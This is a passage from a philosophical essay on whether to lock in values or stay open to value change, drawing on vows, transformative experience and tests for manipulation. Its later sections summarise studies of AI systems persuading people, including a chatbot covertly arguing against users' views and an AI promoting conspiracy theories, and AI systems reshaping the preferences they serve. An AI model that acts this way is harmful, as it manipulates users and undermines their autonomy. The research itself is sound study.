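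Under Dutch law, patients can consent in advance to compulsory treatment, but clinicians can override an advance refusal if the patient poses a risk of serious harm and meets the other legal criteria, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. Whether the patient's earlier or later wishes prevail therefore depends partly on what other people think is safe, as well as on when the patient was thinking clearly.

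### Marriages and religious vows

Marriage vows come closer to binding against conversion, because people can fall out of love without any illness clouding their judgment. In 1997 Louisiana became the first US state to offer "covenant marriage", in which couples have counselling before the wedding and accept stricter limits on divorce. Arizona and Arkansas followed. According to ABA Journal's *When does marriage become a legal trap?*, a spouse who wants a divorce must prove grounds such as adultery, abuse, imprisonment or long abandonment. In one case involving alleged emotional abuse, a court dismissed the petition because the couple had not yet lived apart for the required two years.

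Few couples choose covenant marriage. Louisiana issued 390,893 marriage licences between 1997 and 2007, and Religion News Service reported that only 4,112 of them, or 1.05%, were for covenant marriages. ABA Journal puts the share at 1–3% across the three states that offer it. Maricopa County, Arizona, had 558 covenant marriages and 128,500 ordinary ones between 2020 and 2025, so about 0.4% were covenant marriages.

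The 99% of couples who don't choose covenant marriage may still want to stay together. Some will not have heard of it, and others may fear being trapped with a violent spouse. But many people who sincerely promise to stay together for life apparently don't want a court to hold them to that promise. Wanting to keep a commitment is different from wanting someone to enforce it. The leader could likewise hope that she and her successors will always care about animals without wanting machines to enforce this.

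The couples who do bind themselves are not always thinking clearly at the time. One woman trying to leave a covenant marriage told a divorce lawyer that she had been in "premarital bliss" when she agreed to it and hadn't given divorce two seconds of thought. Unlike Ulysses, who saw his situation clearly when he arranged to be bound but not afterwards, she arguably saw hers clearly only later, when she wanted to leave.

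Even religions that take vows very seriously usually provide a way out. New members of Catholic religious orders take temporary vows, normally for three to six years, before taking perpetual ones. After perpetual vows, they may ask for release only for the gravest reasons, and a Church authority, often the Holy See, decides. Theravada Buddhist monks can leave by telling someone who understands them that they are giving up the monastic life.

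In Jewish law, a sage or a panel of three can annul a vow if they find that the person would not have made it had he taken some fact into account. In the Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, Rabbi Eliezer holds that this fact could be something that happened only after the vow, but the majority disagrees. On the majority's view, annulment depends on what the person would have done if he had better understood his situation at the time, and a later change of heart does not have the same standing.

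### Keeping what already exists

A traditionalist may care less about keeping promises to herself than about preserving certain things in the world. G. A. Cohen defended this attitude in *Rescuing Conservatism*, arguing that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with somewhat more valuable ones. A museum that would willingly destroy a good painting to make room for a slightly better one cares only about how much value the painting has, whereas someone who values the painting itself wants it to survive.

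Cohen thought people also value some things because of a personal connection to them. He had used the same eraser for decades and did not want a new one, although he knew it had no special merit. He did not think the reason to preserve things was absolute or that it applied to injustice, so someone could share his attitude and still want to abolish serfdom.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler finds it hard to understand how someone could value things and yet see no reason to sustain them or carry them into the future. In *The Normativity of Tradition*, he also writes that a tradition can hold more experience than any individual could gather in a lifetime. It can make people feel at home in time, in something like the way a familiar place makes them feel at home in space. A person who takes part in a tradition can see herself as looking after something that began long before her and may continue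 long after she dies.

A woman who says the same prayers as her great-grandmother can accept that after long reflection she might give them up for something she would then like better, and still not want this to happen. By Cohen's reasoning, a replacement's being better isn't a sufficient reason to make the exchange. She sees the end of the practice as a loss that her later satisfaction would not make up for, and she can hold this view without being afraid of evidence or too lazy to think. An anti-realist can be just as attached to particular things as a realist, although Cohen's talk of intrinsic value may suggest moral realism.

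This is a good reason to want some things to last, but it doesn't always support locking in anyone's values. A government could protect a cathedral long after most of its citizens had become atheists. But a practice like prayer dies if nobody cares about it, so the woman does have a reason to want people to go on valuing the prayers. Even then, a permanent rule about how to pray might harm the tradition. Traditions usually last because each generation reinterprets them, and in some traditions people hand down the practice of arguing too. Free debate is also an existing practice that many people value, which gives them a reason of Cohen's kind to oppose any lock-in that would end it.

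### Making a conviction unshakeable

A vow or a contract restrains what people do, but they can still change their minds. The self-editing that MacAskill foresees in the Forethought essay could make some changes of mind impossible. It would be easiest for digital people, whose minds would be software, but neuroscience might eventually make it possible for biological people too. A political extremist might give himself an irrevocable preference for his party to show his loyalty. Ordinary people might face pressure to do something similar if their community expected them to make themselves permanently abhor any view it considers racist or communist.

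The young Russian's later self can still argue with his wife, but the extremist makes sure that he will never have a later self who disagrees, so nobody has to decide between two selves. He also satisfies both of Bratman's conditions, because he will never regret his loyalty and would be horrified to betray it. But Hinchman's toxin case suggests that this should not reassure us, because the way the extremist altered his mind will keep him from regret whether or not the party turns out to deserve his support.

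If he supports the party because he thinks it helps the poor, he might be making a mistake by his own standards, since his loyalty would survive even if the party began to starve them. He would do better to make his concern for the poor unshakeable and leave his opinion of the party open to evidence. And if he alters himself only to impress his comrades, he may not have a conserving meta-preference at all. He might be relieved if the procedure were illegal, because then nobody could expect it of him.

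But another extremist might love the party for its own sake and want to love it forever. Premise 1 gives him a reason to go ahead, just as it gives Ben a reason to reflect.

### What an anti-realist can say in reply

One reply is that people like this would change their minds if they knew more, which is plausible when a commitment rests on a belief about the world. A zealot who obeys a teacher because he thinks the teacher works miracles would probably not want to keep obeying a fraud. An anti-realist can point this out without assuming that growth is good, because she appeals to the zealot's present reasons. Rabbis who annul vows make a similar appeal to the reasons of the person who made the vow.

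The reply fails if it means that the zealot's informed self has authority over him regardless of what he wants now. He wants to keep his faith even if reflection would change it, so he has already refused to defer to the person he would become. Insisting that the informed self is right anyway would assume what he denies. Learning more might also make some people more conservative. Ben could learn how often revolutions in values have ended badly and lose much of his enthusiasm for change.

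Another reply is that a commitment binds only the person who makes it. A nun's vow of obedience does not oblige anyone else to obey, and the bipolar patients did not ask doctors to overrule other patients. An anti-realist can use this to show that many conserving wishes provide no reason for global lock-in. If Dina only wishes never to betray her own ideals, she can keep them while other people's values continue to change.

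The reply does not work on someone whose wish is about the world. The woman who says her great-grandmother's prayers wants the practice to survive her, and a zealot may want everyone to share his faith forever. Telling them that they have no right to bind others is making a moral claim. Anti-realists can make moral claims, and can oppose the zealot because they value other people's freedom, but he may not share that value. The reply could also backfire, because Ben's wish for his own values to grow does not obviously give him a say over anyone else's, including those of people born later.

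The remaining reply is that most real vows allow release. This is evidence about what people want, and it does not assume that openness is better. Members of Catholic orders and couples who choose covenant marriage are among the most committed people, yet even they accept an exit in some circumstances. If this reflects their own wishes, few of them would want to fix their values irreversibly. They might prefer a lock-in that some trusted group could reverse for very serious reasons.

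But the exits may not reflect the wishes of the people who make the vows. Legislators may have insisted on them to protect abused spouses, and churches may have added them because unhappy monks and nuns cause trouble. The young Russian wanted his wife to refuse him whatever he said. Some people would reject any release clause. An anti-realist who relies on what people already want has to count that wish too, according to how strongly they hold it.

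## Choosing value changes that cannot be judged in advance

People who want to grow, like the student who hopes a philosophy course will change her, often can't say which values they will end up with, whereas people who take vows know which values they want to keep. If people can't judge how their values will change, it is hard to see how they can have good reason to want the change, or how Ben can give an 8 to a future that follows values he has never held.

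### The vampire's offer

L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines an invitation from Dracula. You have a few moments to decide whether to become a vampire, and you will never get another chance. A friend who has accepted is sure that you would be very happy, but he can't explain why, because you have to become a vampire to understand. You may also doubt his word, since becoming a vampire may have made him like being one.

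Paul calls this a transformative experience because it would change you in two ways. It would be epistemically transformative because it would teach you what a new kind of experience is like. You could not have learned this from a description, just as someone who has never seen colours can't learn what light blue looks like from being told about it. It would also be personally transformative because it would change some of what you care about most.

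Paul thinks that emigrating, joining the military or having a child can have the same structure. Suppose a woman can have a child, has enough money and a willing partner, and wants to decide whether to have one by comparing what her life would be like with and without a child. The argument that she can't decide this way runs as follows.

1. To choose in the way decision theorists recommend, she gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total.
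2. The value she gives to being a parent depends largely on what it would be like for her.
3. Only becoming a parent can teach her what it would be like.
4. She therefore has no value to put into the calculation.

Personal transformation makes this worse. Even if she could foresee the broken nights, she would not know how she would feel about them once parenthood had changed her. Paul observes that some parents get roughly what they expected, and others find that the life doesn't suit them. Still others are surprised but change in ways that lead them to welcome the surprise.

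Several critics reject step 3, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that parenthood might then not be transformative for that person, because the relevant change came earlier. The John Templeton Foundation reports that Paul and a colleague are surveying parents before and after a birth to find out whether the parents feel they learned something profound that they could have learned only from the experience. Such a feeling would support step 3, though parents could be wrong about what they might have learned in other ways.

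Other critics doubt that step 4 follows. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. You could sensibly decide to look, because you can know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. But if looking into the box also changed what people cared about, their praise would be no more reassuring than the vampire's.

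### Choosing in order to find out

Paul suggests that the woman ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, instead of trying to predict whether she would enjoy it. She can know now whether she wants to discover this. If she does, she can choose rationally, and the choice will be authentically hers.

This sounds like a growth meta-preference, since she would accept a change in her values without knowing the result. But a wish for discovery is easier to satisfy. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) points out, war makes some people kinder and others more callous. A soldier who became callous would still have satisfied a wish to discover who he would become. The philosophy student also cares how her values change, so discovery alone would not satisfy her.

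A wish for discovery also gives the leader of the dominant state no reason to avoid lock-in. She could lock in her present values, retire to read philosophy and still find out who she became. Premise 3 of the argument from wanting to grow requires her to want the future to follow her new values, and she can be curious about herself without wanting that. Paul also writes that people form themselves in response to what they discover. A wish to form oneself in this way is closer to a wish to grow, but it is still about one's own life.

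The proposal has problems even as advice to individuals. Someone who has a child just to find out who she will become seems to overlook the child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agnes Callard also objects that a wish for discovery gives no way to rank discoveries. It can't help someone choose between becoming a parent and becoming a nun, for instance, because both would be revealing.

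In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) adds that the value of an outcome depends on many things besides novelty. If one of them is unknown, he sees no more reason to consider only novelty than to consider only, say, moral value. The leader would have to be very curious to choose by novelty alone, because that would mean ignoring what might happen to animals.

### Giving future selves a say

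Pettigrew thinks that people can treat uncertainty about their future values like any other uncertainty. Suppose that 10% of parents score being a parent at 10, 60% score it at 3, and 30% score it at −12. A man who is thinking of adopting, and has no better evidence, can use these figures as odds:

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If he scores staying child-free at 0, he should not adopt. Paul objects that the man would be letting "Big Data" decide for him. Pettigrew replies that the man uses the statistics only as evidence about what he himself would come to value. This seems right, but the philosopher Sarah Moss raises a more worrying objection, arguing that he doesn't know the odds if he can't rule out belonging to an unusual group to which they don't apply. The leader is worse off still, since nobody has statistics on how societies turned out after centuries of reflection.

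Even with perfect predictions, people would need to decide whose values to use. Pettigrew compares a person to a corporation made up of her past, present and future selves. Her present self is the chief executive and has to choose for them all. To score an outcome, the present self takes a weighted average of the scores each self would give it if it happened.

His example is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She expects police work to frustrate her as she is now, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she also expects that joining would make her value conformity more, and that she would then like the job. If she ignores her past selves, the choice depends on how much weight she gives her present self.

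| Job | Present self's score | Future self's score | Average if present self has weight 0.5 | Average if present self has weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Conservation officer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She should join the police if she gives her present self a weight below 5/7, or about 0.71, and choose conservation if the weight is higher. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) says that people should normally give every self some weight, though they need not give any to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. They otherwise have some freedom, and may favour selves who are more like them.

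According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Paul also argues that Pettigrew's method needs a common scale for the feelings of different selves, and that it is hard to know whether the future officer's 10 is more than three times Aneri's present 3.

An anti-realist can also ask why the present self should give other selves any weight. Under premise 1, Ann's reasons come from her current values, and she doesn't care whether her later values are satisfied. If Pettigrew says she ought to care, he relies on a norm she may not accept. Ben does care, and his 8 for a future under changed values already includes the weight he gives to his later self. Pettigrew's method can help Ben work out what his wish to grow implies, but it gives Ann no reason to share that wish.

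The method can also reward people for becoming easier to please. Pettigrew imagines a café with two set menus. One is a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, followed by lemon sorbet. The other is a pill that makes you hate dark chocolate ice cream, followed by dark chocolate ice cream. You should obviously choose the first. But suppose the leader could take a pill that would make her delighted with a world without art. Her later self's delight would count in favour of that world. She could avoid this by giving that self little or no weight, but then she would be using her present values to decide how much each future self counts.

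### Being glad afterwards

People often justify a hard choice by saying they will be glad they made it. Harman argues that this is poor reasoning in general. Pettigrew retells one of her examples as the story of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, but she will have a different child. If she doesn't wait, she will be glad she didn't, because she will love her child and would not swap that child for any other. But the fact that she will be glad is a bad reason for her to become pregnant now.

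Requiring that she also want the outcome beforehand doesn't help much. In another of Pettigrew's cases, a man scores being a parent at 128 and being child-free at 120. If he adopts, he will find life as a parent much worse than he now expects and score it at 12, but he will score being child-free at only 8. So he prefers being a parent both before and after adopting. But if his present scores get three-quarters of the weight and his later scores get the rest, adopting is worth 99 on average. Staying child-free would leave his values unchanged, so it is worth 120. His later gladness shows only that he prefers his life to the alternative, which he could do even if he thought his life had gone badly.

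The leader should therefore not be very reassured if her successors would be pleased with the values they had reached. Likewise, if a society were glad that it had locked in its values, that would not be good evidence that it was right to do so.

Expected regret can mislead people as well. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. She knows that writing it would raise her literary standards, so the finished book would disappoint her and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. But even if she regretted writing the novel, she might be glad that her taste had improved, so regret doesn't always show that a change was for the worse.

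### Taking smaller steps

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought some decisions are too big to make rationally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these decisions transform a person's core beliefs and desires, and she can't take them back. She has no neutral standpoint from which to make them, since the values she would use are the ones at stake. But Ullmann-Margalit thought people could still act reasonably by making the change less abrupt and keeping the option to reverse it. A couple unsure about marriage, for example, might live together first.

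This is sensible advice for someone who wants to grow but doesn't trust herself to predict the result. It counts against lock-in, which is about as hard to reverse as a decision can be, and against any sudden leap to new values.

Small steps can still add up to a large change in someone's values. A woman smiles at a new acquaintance, then has coffee with him, then dinner. Decades later, her life and priorities have changed in ways she could not have imagined, but she never had to decide on the whole change at once. She may be delighted, but a society could reach terrible values in the same way, through steps that each seemed harmless.

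### Learning to love music

Callard thinks gradual change can be rational even when people can't foresee where it leads. In *Aspiration*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast she hosts with the economist Robin Hanson, she defines aspiration as the rational process of coming to value something new for its own sake. A student who wants to appreciate classical music can't yet hear most of what is good in it. She has a glimpse of it, perhaps from a few pieces she has enjoyed and from people whose taste she trusts. She goes to concerts and listens closely because she expects to find more. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic" because the student is acting in anticipation of a value she will grasp properly only later.

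Callard distinguishes aspiration from pursuing a value one already has and from just being open to new experiences. Someone who tries to enjoy exercise because it will make her healthier is pursuing a value she already has, and so is someone who wants a grand career and already appreciates everything that makes it attractive. The music student is more than open to new experiences because she makes an effort to like what she hears. That effort can go wrong, as when someone keeps trying to fall in love with a person who doesn't suit them.

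If Callard is right, people have more basis for many transformative choices than Paul suggests. A couple may spend years learning about parenthood and imagining themselves as parents before they decide to have a child. The music student is also a better model for a growth meta-preference than the vampire, because her present reasons guide the change even though she can't foresee where it will end.

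Hanson was not convinced that the music student's values change. He said he mostly hears about value change as something people fear. He argued that if he tries mushrooms and likes them, he has learned that he is the sort of person who likes them, and perhaps always was. Decision theorists could likewise describe the student as finding out which of several possible people she is. Callard answered that we could just as well say that someone who learns a geometry theorem was always the sort of person who would believe it. That person has still learned something, and Callard thinks people can learn values too.

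The disagreement matters for lock-in. If Hanson is right, the leader could lock in an instruction to find out what people would like and give it to them, and nobody would lose much. But if Callard is right, some of the values people would come to have don't exist yet, even in hidden form, and may never exist if nobody works to acquire them.

Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people's values really do change, in the sense that they could have developed differently. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a powerful state can keep the peace. If both are possible, the child did not already have the adult's view in hidden form. Ammann also argues that human minds are too limited to represent every situation in advance, so people can't already have values about all the situations they will meet.

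If the leader's deepest value is as vague as the child's hatred of violence, it could develop in very different directions, and locking it in would still leave open which of them the future should take. This is a reply to the objection that only shallow values change. The objection is plausible for a man who learns to love poetry, since he may have valued pleasure all along and simply found a new source of it.

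### Can people doubt their own values?

In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, Hanson gave a reason for revising values that doesn't depend on wanting to grow. He thinks people pick up most of what is in their heads quickly and carelessly, from sources such as parents and films, and should be ready to replace some of it once they realise this. One way to find what needs replacing is to check whether their values are consistent.

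Callard answered that this relies on valuing consistency. She loves buying dresses and also wants space in her bedroom, and she can't work out which desire she should give up just by noticing that they conflict. She also thinks that, strictly speaking, people can't doubt a value, because doubting something means asking whether it is true, and valuing involves desires and emotions as well as beliefs.

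Hanson said he didn't need that sense of "doubt". He said people can examine a value the same way they examine a belief, by holding the others fixed. Callard accepted this, but she thinks more radical changes happen when people come to value more fully something they already care about, and some of their other values then become less prominent.

An anti-realist can accept both methods, since neither requires moral truths. A person can test her love of luxury against her concern for the poor, or she can spend time with poor people and find that luxury interests her less. In both cases the change begins with something she already cares about. That makes her wish to grow easier to understand, but it also suggests that the wish may not extend to values unconnected to her present ones.

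### Futures a person can recognise

Even people with no wish to grow may have a prudential reason to keep their options open. Someone who isn't sure what she will want to study might choose a university that teaches many subjects over one that is slightly better at the subject she likes now. This makes sense if the chance that she will change her mind, multiplied by how much she would lose by being stuck, is greater than what she gives up to keep the choice open.

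Nobody can keep every conceivable future open, however. In its recent form, the argument covers only futures that meet two conditions.

- **She can grasp the future in outline.** She must be able to see it as an example of some broad value she already has, such as love, excellence or service. She doesn't need to want it now or know what it would be like. A childless woman can recognise parenthood as a life of love, even if Paul is right that she can't know what it is like.
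- **She could come to live it.** A woman of seventy may see medicine as a life of service, but if she has no time left to train, she gains nothing by paying to keep that career open. The route can depend on a reform, provided that it is one people could reasonably agree to.

Nobody has yet thought of many of the futures people will later care about, so these futures can't be assessed individually. The argument therefore also favours free inquiry and other general practices that allow new ways of life to appear. People can try these ways of life for a limited period and withdraw if they go badly.

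The first condition is hard to apply. If "excellence" is broad enough to cover any skilled activity, it covers making paperclips, and the condition excludes almost nothing. But if people describe their values more precisely, they may rule out changes they would have been grateful for. Still, the condition does reveal a gap in Ben's scores. When he gave an 8 to a future under changed values, he was probably thinking of familiar kinds of growth, such as caring about more animals or learning to love a different kind of art, rather than anything like Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self. The ordinary Carlsmith can barely understand that self's ideal world, and Ben may have no score for it.

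How much this matters depends on how likely such values are. Suppose Ben's 30% chance of change consists of a 20% chance of familiar change and a 10% chance of alien change. Openness is then worth at least 8.6 to him, even if he gives a future under alien values 0. Lock-in is worth at most 8.4, even if he gives a full 10 to a future in which it has kept alien values out. He should therefore stay open whatever he thinks of the alien values. Now suppose the chances are 10% for familiar change and 20% for alien change. Openness could be worth anything from 7.8 to 9.8, and lock-in anything from 7.2 to 9.2. His present preferences no longer settle the question, because these ranges overlap and he doesn't have the scores that would decide it.

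Ben might reach alien values through a series of changes that he could each understand when he came to it. A medieval peasant could not have made much sense of present-day values, but each generation in between could mostly understand the next. If Ben wants the future to follow whatever values he reaches by steps like these, his wish covers values he can't now imagine. This wish is much stronger than wanting to become more compassionate or to love music, and someone could easily want either of those without it.

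## Telling endorsed reflection from drift, manipulation and corruption

A person can understand every step of a change in their values and still have good reason to dread it. An altruist could follow every chapter of the novel in Carlsmith's example and finish as an egoist. Ben would call that corruption. He wants endorsed reflection, which is value change through a process he accepts as a good way for his values to change. He does not want value drift, which is change that nobody chose and that does not happen for reasons he accepts. He also does not want someone else to manipulate him into new values.

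Whether Ben should avoid lock-in depends partly on how much of the change he expects would be corruption. If c is the part of his 30% chance of change that comes from corruption, then on the scores he gave earlier, openness is worth 9.4 − 6c and lock-in is worth 7.6 + 8c. The two are equal when c is about 0.13. So if he thinks corruption accounts for more than about 13 of the 30 percentage points, he should lock in his values even though he wants to grow.

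A realist can say that good changes bring people closer to the moral truth. An anti-realist can say something similar only when a change depends on a factual belief, as when Alfred learns that his puppy is a robot. Carlsmith has a second case in which no fact is in dispute. People who spend time in a machine that produces bliss regularly come to think that being in it is the highest good. The machine gives their brains a strong reward signal of the same kind that comes with travel, fine food or romantic love. You now care about many things besides pleasure, but you learn that the machine would affect you in the same way. The machine might be addictive, or it might show you how good such experiences are.

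### Asking the person

An obvious test is whether the person approved of the change beforehand. An altruist who knows that the novel would make her an egoist will refuse to read it, so her conversion would fail the test. But most readers don't know this, and they approve of reading the novel without having any view about becoming egoists. Whether their conversion passes depends on whether they have to approve of the reading or of its effect.

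If people only have to approve of the activity, the test admits too much. Carlsmith imagines people who happily agree to look at whirling pixels that will reprogram them. If they have to approve of the outcome, the test excludes the philosophy student, who can't name the values she hopes to acquire. It also excludes changes people didn't seek, such as when a friend's story about a caged dog makes you start to rethink pork. Better forecasts would not solve the problem. Carlsmith points out that he could know exactly what he would think after reading the novel and still not know whether to trust that later opinion.

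Someone turned into a paperclip-maker by some procedure would approve of the change afterwards as readily as someone changed by the novel. Their approval also depends on when we ask. Suppose Parfit's young Russian became a socialist by reading and arguing. At twenty-five he approves of how he reached his ideals, but later, as a cynical landowner, he regards it as youthful foolishness. The same change passes the test of later approval at one age and fails it at the other.

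Requiring approval both before and after a change would exclude the novel and the machine, along with many changes that people are grateful for. A man who grew up despising his neighbours' religion might have been disgusted at twenty to learn that he would come to respect it.

### Changing for reasons

Under another test, a change is acceptable if it came about through reasons. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

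People seem to respond to reasons, at least about matters of fact. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment where an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. It was much less effective when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Belief fell by about 12 points when it offered relevant facts and counterarguments without any explicit aim of persuading, and by about 9 points when the researchers warned participants that it would try to persuade them. Neither effect was detectably weaker than the standard version's, so the effect did not depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

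But people who respond to reasons can still be overwhelmed by them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems reliably persuaded better than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The advantage seemed to come from producing more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. A listener can check any one of the AI's reasons but may not have time to check them all.

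Bad reasons can also change people's minds. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief in the conspiracy as well as lower it, and participants reported more trust in AI after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

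Requiring accuracy therefore helps with factual beliefs, but it doesn't rule out the egoist novel, which is already accurate. An anti-realist also has to say what counts as a reason for changing a value. The natural answer is a consideration that connects with something the person already cares about. But most altruists care about themselves to some extent, so the novel could change their values by giving them such reasons. The same test would exclude Huck's sympathy for Jim, which grew without any argument, and probably a parent's love for a new baby.

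### Influences that would work whatever the message

Carlsmith considers the idea that an influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. A pattern of pixels that could convince you of anything fails this test, and so does a drug that makes people believe the next thing they hear. The usual explanation is that such influences do not track the truth. An anti-realist can't use that explanation, but she can say that if a method could instil any value, whoever controls it decides what people end up valuing.

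The test excludes too much. People grow attached to their home town and family, and would have grown just as attached to different ones, but few of them think this means they were manipulated.

The novel also passes the test, because its effect depends on its content, and a cookery book would not have the same effect. The machine is harder to classify. If its makers could attach the same reward signal to counting bricks, people would presumably come to love counting bricks, which suggests that the machine fails. But the same reasoning could also rule out the pleasures of travel and food, and much of any happy childhood.

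It can also be unclear what counts as "the same influence". The AI in the experiment by Costello and colleagues shifted people's beliefs in whichever direction the researchers chose, so in one sense the same influence worked for either message. But the AI needed different arguments for each side. A skilled barrister can also persuade people of either side, and we do not usually take this as a reason never to listen to barristers.

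### The history of an attitude

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing because they cannot get what they first wanted. A woman in a country that bars women from office might lose interest in politics this way. Her indifference is sincere, and she may be calm, consistent and well informed. The problem seems to be how it came about. People living under a permanent regime could come to like it in the same way.

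The philosopher Alfred Mele makes a similar point with an example of two academics. One has worked hard all her life because she loves her subject. Her easy-going colleague is brainwashed overnight and wakes up with the same devotion. The two now have the same values and would give the same answers about whether they endorse them, so a test of their present attitudes alone can't tell them apart.

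Franklin and colleagues report Colburn's view that subliminal influence is wrong because people who don't know what caused their preferences can't correctly understand why they have them. This standard rules out histories of manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and deliberately shaping one's own character. It works well for Betty, who would drop her cause if she learned that she had taken it up to impress Beatrice. It does not help with the novel or the machine, because both can change people's values even when they know the cause, as with a convert to egoism who can name the book that converted her.

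John Christman's test asks whether the person would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it while it was happening. Most altruists would have resisted the novel, so the test excludes its influence. The test also suits an anti-realist because the standard comes from the person herself. It has two drawbacks. First, someone halfway through the novel may already be egoist enough not to resist the second half, so the answer depends on which moment we choose. Second, the test excludes Huck's change, because he would have tried to stop it if he had noticed that his days on the raft were making him unwilling to betray a runaway slave.

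### Being able to turn back

Ammann, who argued that people's values really do change, also has a procedural account of which changes are legitimate. She judges a change by how it came about rather than by whether the result is good, much as political philosophers often judge governments. Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea.

- Daniel once fell asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening carefully and comes to love the music.
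- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it.
- Finley has no feelings about jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later, they are obsessed.

Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. The cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave, even if she chose her first visits freely. Finley's case is in between, because the algorithm served a company's interests and may have exploited a weakness for compulsive viewing, but it did not coerce anyone.

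This test explains Elsa's case better than the others do, because it doesn't depend on whether she approves afterwards or whether the cult's claims about jazz are accurate. It is less helpful with Carlsmith's cases. A reader can close the novel at any page, and the machine may have an exit that always works, but each chapter or session can reduce the person's wish to leave. If being able to stop includes still wanting to, falling in love also fails the test.

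Some welcome changes, such as having a child, also can't be interrupted partway. One reader of Ammann's work compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle is dangerous. Ammann found this objection somewhat persuasive, and accepts that insisting on legitimacy means missing some good changes, but she thinks that dropping the requirement would risk much worse. She offers self-determination as a starting point for a theory of legitimacy, and wants to test it against parenting and education, where adults shape children's values long before the children can consent.

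In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI system can prevent legitimate change without censorship. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, she describes "value collapse", in which people express a value as an explicit measure and then stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. For example, a school that introduces grade averages may gradually lose sight of curiosity and wisdom. A person sorting job applications might learn from an unusual one that the firm needs something it had never thought to ask for, but an AI system that applies the firm's existing criteria more strictly would discard that application.

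Nobody in these examples is trying to manipulate anyone, so protecting people from manipulators would not be enough. The leader of the dominant state should worry particularly about value collapse. To lock in her concern for animals, she has to write it down in a form machines can enforce, and the written version may change what she and her successors notice about animals.

### Noise, drift and covert persuasion

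Before applying any of these tests, one has to know that somebody's values have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They described the patients by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed around 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Changes were more common when the choice involved more trade-offs.

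These sessions took place within about two weeks, so probably few participants had revised their deepest values. If the leader permanently fixed the moral judgments she gave on a single afternoon, they would probably include some that she would have reversed within days. That gives her a reason to wait, but only long enough to answer the same questions several times.

Some participants relied increasingly on the feature they thought most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be mental fatigue, since looking at one feature is easier than weighing eight. Or the participants could have been working out what they cared about. Fatigue would be a case of drift, and working out what one cares about could be endorsed reflection, but both could produce exactly the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices are not enough and that people also need to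 give their reasons.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied influence that people did not know about. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

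This should reassure anyone who fears that a chatbot with a hidden agenda can easily change people's politics in a couple of months, but it is weaker evidence about the slow drift that matters for lock-in. If the covert effect kept accumulating at the same rate, which nobody has shown, it would add up to 6 or 7 points a year. The participants may also have seen few covert arguments, because the chatbot waited for the subject to come up. And a person can change her mind about an economic policy because she has learned about its effects, without changing her values.

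The size of an effect also does not show whether it was legitimate. The covert chatbot had almost no effect, but it still fails Colburn's test, because the few people it influenced could not have understood why their views changed. The open conversation had a much larger effect and let people argue back. Whether Ben would welcome that 21-point change depends on what the chatbot said and whether participants would still agree after checking it.

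### AI systems that change the preferences they serve

An AI system can change people's preferences even if nobody wants it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how. Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the move. The system tries to maximize the total score.

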